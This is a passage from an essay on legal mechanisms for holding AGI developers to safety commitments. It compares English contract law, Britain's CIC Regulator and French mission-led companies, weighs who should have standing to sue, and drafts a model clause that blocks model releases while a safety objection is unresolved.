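English law makes it easier to give rights to people who do not exist yet. Under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, a contract can give rights to a class of people even if none of them has been born when the parties sign. In theory, a developer could promise something to everyone alive in 2100. But the Act does not apply to a company's constitution, so English founders would have to put the promise in a separate contract. They would also be wise to name one enforcer, since giving everyone the right to sue would allow billions of lawsuits.

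A contract has two further advantages in Delaware. The institute probably would not need 2% of the shares, because it would be enforcing a promise rather than the balancing requirement. If the developer also gave the institute a single share, the contract could come under the 2024 law that lets corporations promise their shareholders a veto.

Remedies are the main weakness, because contract damages normally compensate the person who sued, and the institute would lose no money if the developer released a dangerous model. It would need an injunction to stop the release. The directors of Ben & Jerry's sought an injunction against Unilever and failed because they could not show irreparable harm. A safety contract should therefore state that a forbidden release causes harm that money cannot repair. Delaware judges often respect such statements, though they do not have to.

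### Britain's regulator for community interest companies

A community interest company (CIC) is a British company that must benefit the community and keep most of its assets for that purpose. CICs can pay only limited dividends, so the form would be a poor fit for a developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars from investors. But a legislature could give a regulator the same powers over AGI developers that the CIC regulator has over CICs.

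The *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* lets the CIC Regulator investigate a company and sue in its name. The government's *Commentary on Sections* explains that this includes suing directors for breaches of duty. The regulator must cover the company's legal costs, and any director can ask a court to stop the lawsuit.

If the regulator finds mismanagement, or thinks the company no longer serves the community, he can also remove directors. He can appoint a new one whom the company cannot dismiss, or forbid transactions without his consent. In the example, he could stop the developer from selling the model while he investigated, although publishing its weights for free might not count as a transaction.

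The regulator has hardly used these powers. *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) records 37,081 companies, 36 complaints and no formal investigations. Preston's *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* (2026) found that earlier annual reports recorded none either. The regulator, Andy King, also runs Companies House, the national company register, and has nine part-time staff for this work. His office spent about £10 per company in 2024–25, while the Charity Commission has a budget of more than £220 per charity. The government plans to merge the office into Companies House.

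The lack of investigations may be due as much to a lack of complaints as to timidity. Ireland's charity regulator received 681 concerns in 2025 and opened four statutory investigations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Governance issues linger at some charities’* (2026). At that rate, 36 complaints a year would lead to about one investigation every five years. But people do have complaints about CICs. The Fundraising Regulator received 73 about their fundraising in the year to August 2025, and Preston suspects that most of the public has never heard of the CIC Regulator.

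This record shows that a power to sue achieves little without staff who look for breaches. It does not show that a regulator would ignore a famous AI company, because many CICs are small. An AGI regulator could not rely on complaints, because the public would not know about the memo.

### The verifier of a French mission-led company

France relies on inspection instead. Since 2019, a French company has been able to call itself a *société à mission* (mission-led company) if it writes social or environmental objectives into its articles. A committee that includes at least one employee monitors its progress, and an accredited outside verifier checks whether it is meeting its objectives. About 2,600 companies have adopted the status, according to Mediatico's *Sociétés à mission* (2026).

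The first check comes within 18 months for companies with at least 50 employees, and later ones usually come every two years. The verifier can see every document relevant to the mission and must explain its opinion, which the company has to publish. But Service Public's *Quality of “mission business”* (2025), a government guide, explains that the company normally chooses the verifier, for up to six years at a time and twelve in total. A verifier hoping to be reappointed therefore has a financial reason to be lenient.

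If the verifier finds that the company has missed an objective, the public prosecutor or "any interested person" can go to court, including, according to Service Public, competitors and employees. Standing is far wider than in Delaware, but the remedy is much weaker. French Business Law's *Article L210-11 of the French Commercial code* lets the judge order the company to stop calling itself mission-led, and fine it if it refuses. Service Public adds that breaking the mission clause in the articles may also make the company and its directors liable for damages.

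If the developer in the example were French and had promised not to release a model while a safety objection was unresolved, the verifier might take up to two years after a release to reach its adverse opinion. A rival could then have the words *société à mission* removed from the developer's website, but criminals might already have made the virus.

Many companies do not publish the opinion. KPMG (2023) found it missing from 56% of the mission reports it studied in a sample of 50 companies. The French newsletter machineasens, in *Hors-série : Nouveau rapport sur 5 années de société à mission*, looked at 537 companies and found that only 24% had put the opinion on their websites. Of the opinions it found, 78% were positive, which leaves roughly 28 companies with a less favourable one. Companies with bad results may also be the least likely to publish. The newsletter attributes the gaps partly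 to the lack of any authority that checks compliance. There appears to be no official count of how often anyone has gone to court.

A verifier would be more useful to someone who already had a strong right to sue. If it checked each major model before release and sent its opinion to the biosecurity institute, the institute would have evidence while a court could still act.

### Should more people be able to sue?

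The main argument for wide standing is that overstretched public officials bring too few cases, and the British record supports it. If private parties can also sue, a breach is less likely to go unchallenged because one official did not act.

Having someone who can sue quickly matters more for an AI developer than for most charities. An attorney general can recover a charity's stolen money three years later, but enforcement that comes after a model is published is little better than none, because nobody can recall the model.

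There are good arguments against letting more people sue. Rivals may sue for selfish reasons, as Musk's lawsuit suggested, and even sincere plaintiffs may want opposite things. Lacovara imagined an ice cream company whose shareholders sue to make the board accept the highest bid, while employees, local chambers of commerce and environmental groups sue to stop the sale. At an AGI developer, cancer patients could sue to speed up a medical model that a safety group was suing to block.

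Directors might also become too cautious. In the earlier example of the risky medical model, a year's delay led to 600,000 deaths. At that rate, a groundless lawsuit that held up the release for three months would lead to about 150,000. A director who feared personal ruin if she approved a release, but no penalty if she delayed it, would probably delay too often.

Share thresholds address most of these worries poorly. They select for wealth rather than knowledge or honesty, so they would let a rich competitor sue and might stop a safety researcher with better evidence from doing so.

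Requiring a court's permission to sue is a better filter. Suppose 100 people want to sue and five have a good case. A judge who allowed 80% of the good cases and 10% of the bad ones would let through four good cases and about ten bad ones. England already requires permission for derivative suits. But the judge who stopped ClientEarth's case against Shell's directors deferred heavily to the directors' judgement, and similar deference would stop strong lawsuits over safety too.

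Limiting the remedy to disclosure or a temporary halt removes the hope of a large payout and spares honest directors the threat of financial ruin. It does not deter competitors from suing, because a halt is what they want. Naming a single enforcer with no stake in any AI company addresses that problem more directly, and also prevents patients and safety groups from suing for opposite orders.

Judges' experience with other company decisions partly answers the objection that they are not AI experts. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, argued in Fortune in May 2026 that courts already examine whether a board took its job seriously when it sold a company. They could ask the same about safety, without deciding how safe a model is. He wants developers to consult experts, give reasons for their safety policies and make named officers responsible for them.

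A board that never asked for the test results would breach his standard, but the directors in the example might not, because they read the memo, debated it and wrote down their reasons. To stop them, founders would need a rule about what happens when a safety objection remains unresolved.

### A model clause

The following clause answers, in order, the five questions about a fiduciary duty. It would work best if it appeared in both the company's certificate and a contract signed by the company, each director and the enforcer.

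1. The company and each of its directors must obey this clause.
2. Its purpose is to protect people, including those not yet born, from mass death and from AI that escapes human control.
3. If the head of safety or the enforcer objects in writing that a model threatens this purpose, the company may not release the model, or connect it to the internet for tests, until an independent reviewer agrees that the company has dealt with the objection. The enforcer chooses the reviewer, who must decide within 30 days. Lost sales are not an answer to an objection.
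4. The enforcer, a named university institute, may sue. It must have no financial interest in any AI company. The company must send it every safety objection within two days and all safety test results at least 14 days before a release, and must pay it $10 million a year in advance. The institute chooses its own successor. Only a judge may dismiss it, for misconduct or neglect, and nobody may change this clause without its written consent. If it has not acted within ten days of receiving an objection, any director may sue instead.
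5. A judge may order the company to hand over information or to stop a release until the reviewer agrees to it. Everyone who signs accepts that a forbidden release causes harm that money cannot repair. Directors pay damages only if they hide an objection.

In the example, the head of safety's memo would block the release at once. If the directors went ahead anyway, the institute could ask for an emergency order that day, provided it had seen the memo. The judge would have to establish only that a written objection about mass death existed and that no reviewer had cleared it, not whether the model could help someone make a virus. The directors' hour of discussion and their worry about $4 billion in sales would be irrelevant.

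The two-day deadline leaves a gap. The directors released the model the day after their meeting, so the institute might not have heard by then. But the company would have had to send its test results 14 days before the release. If it had sent nothing, the institute could have sued over the missing results as soon as it learned of a launch date.

Directors could still try to avoid the clause. They might appoint a head of safety who never objects, which is why the institute can object too. They might pay the institute's fee late, although it would normally have a year's money in hand. Shareholders could argue that the version in a PBC's certificate conflicts with section 365(a), as they might about OpenAI's mission-only clause. The contract would be harder to attack on that ground, since companies often make promises that limit their later choices. But no court appears to have tested a contract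 like this one, and a judge could decide that it takes too much power from the board.

The institute might also object too often, because it loses nothing when a useful model is late. The 30-day limit on each review reduces the harm from a mistaken objection, but a needless 30-day delay to the medical model would still mean about 49,000 fewer lives saved.
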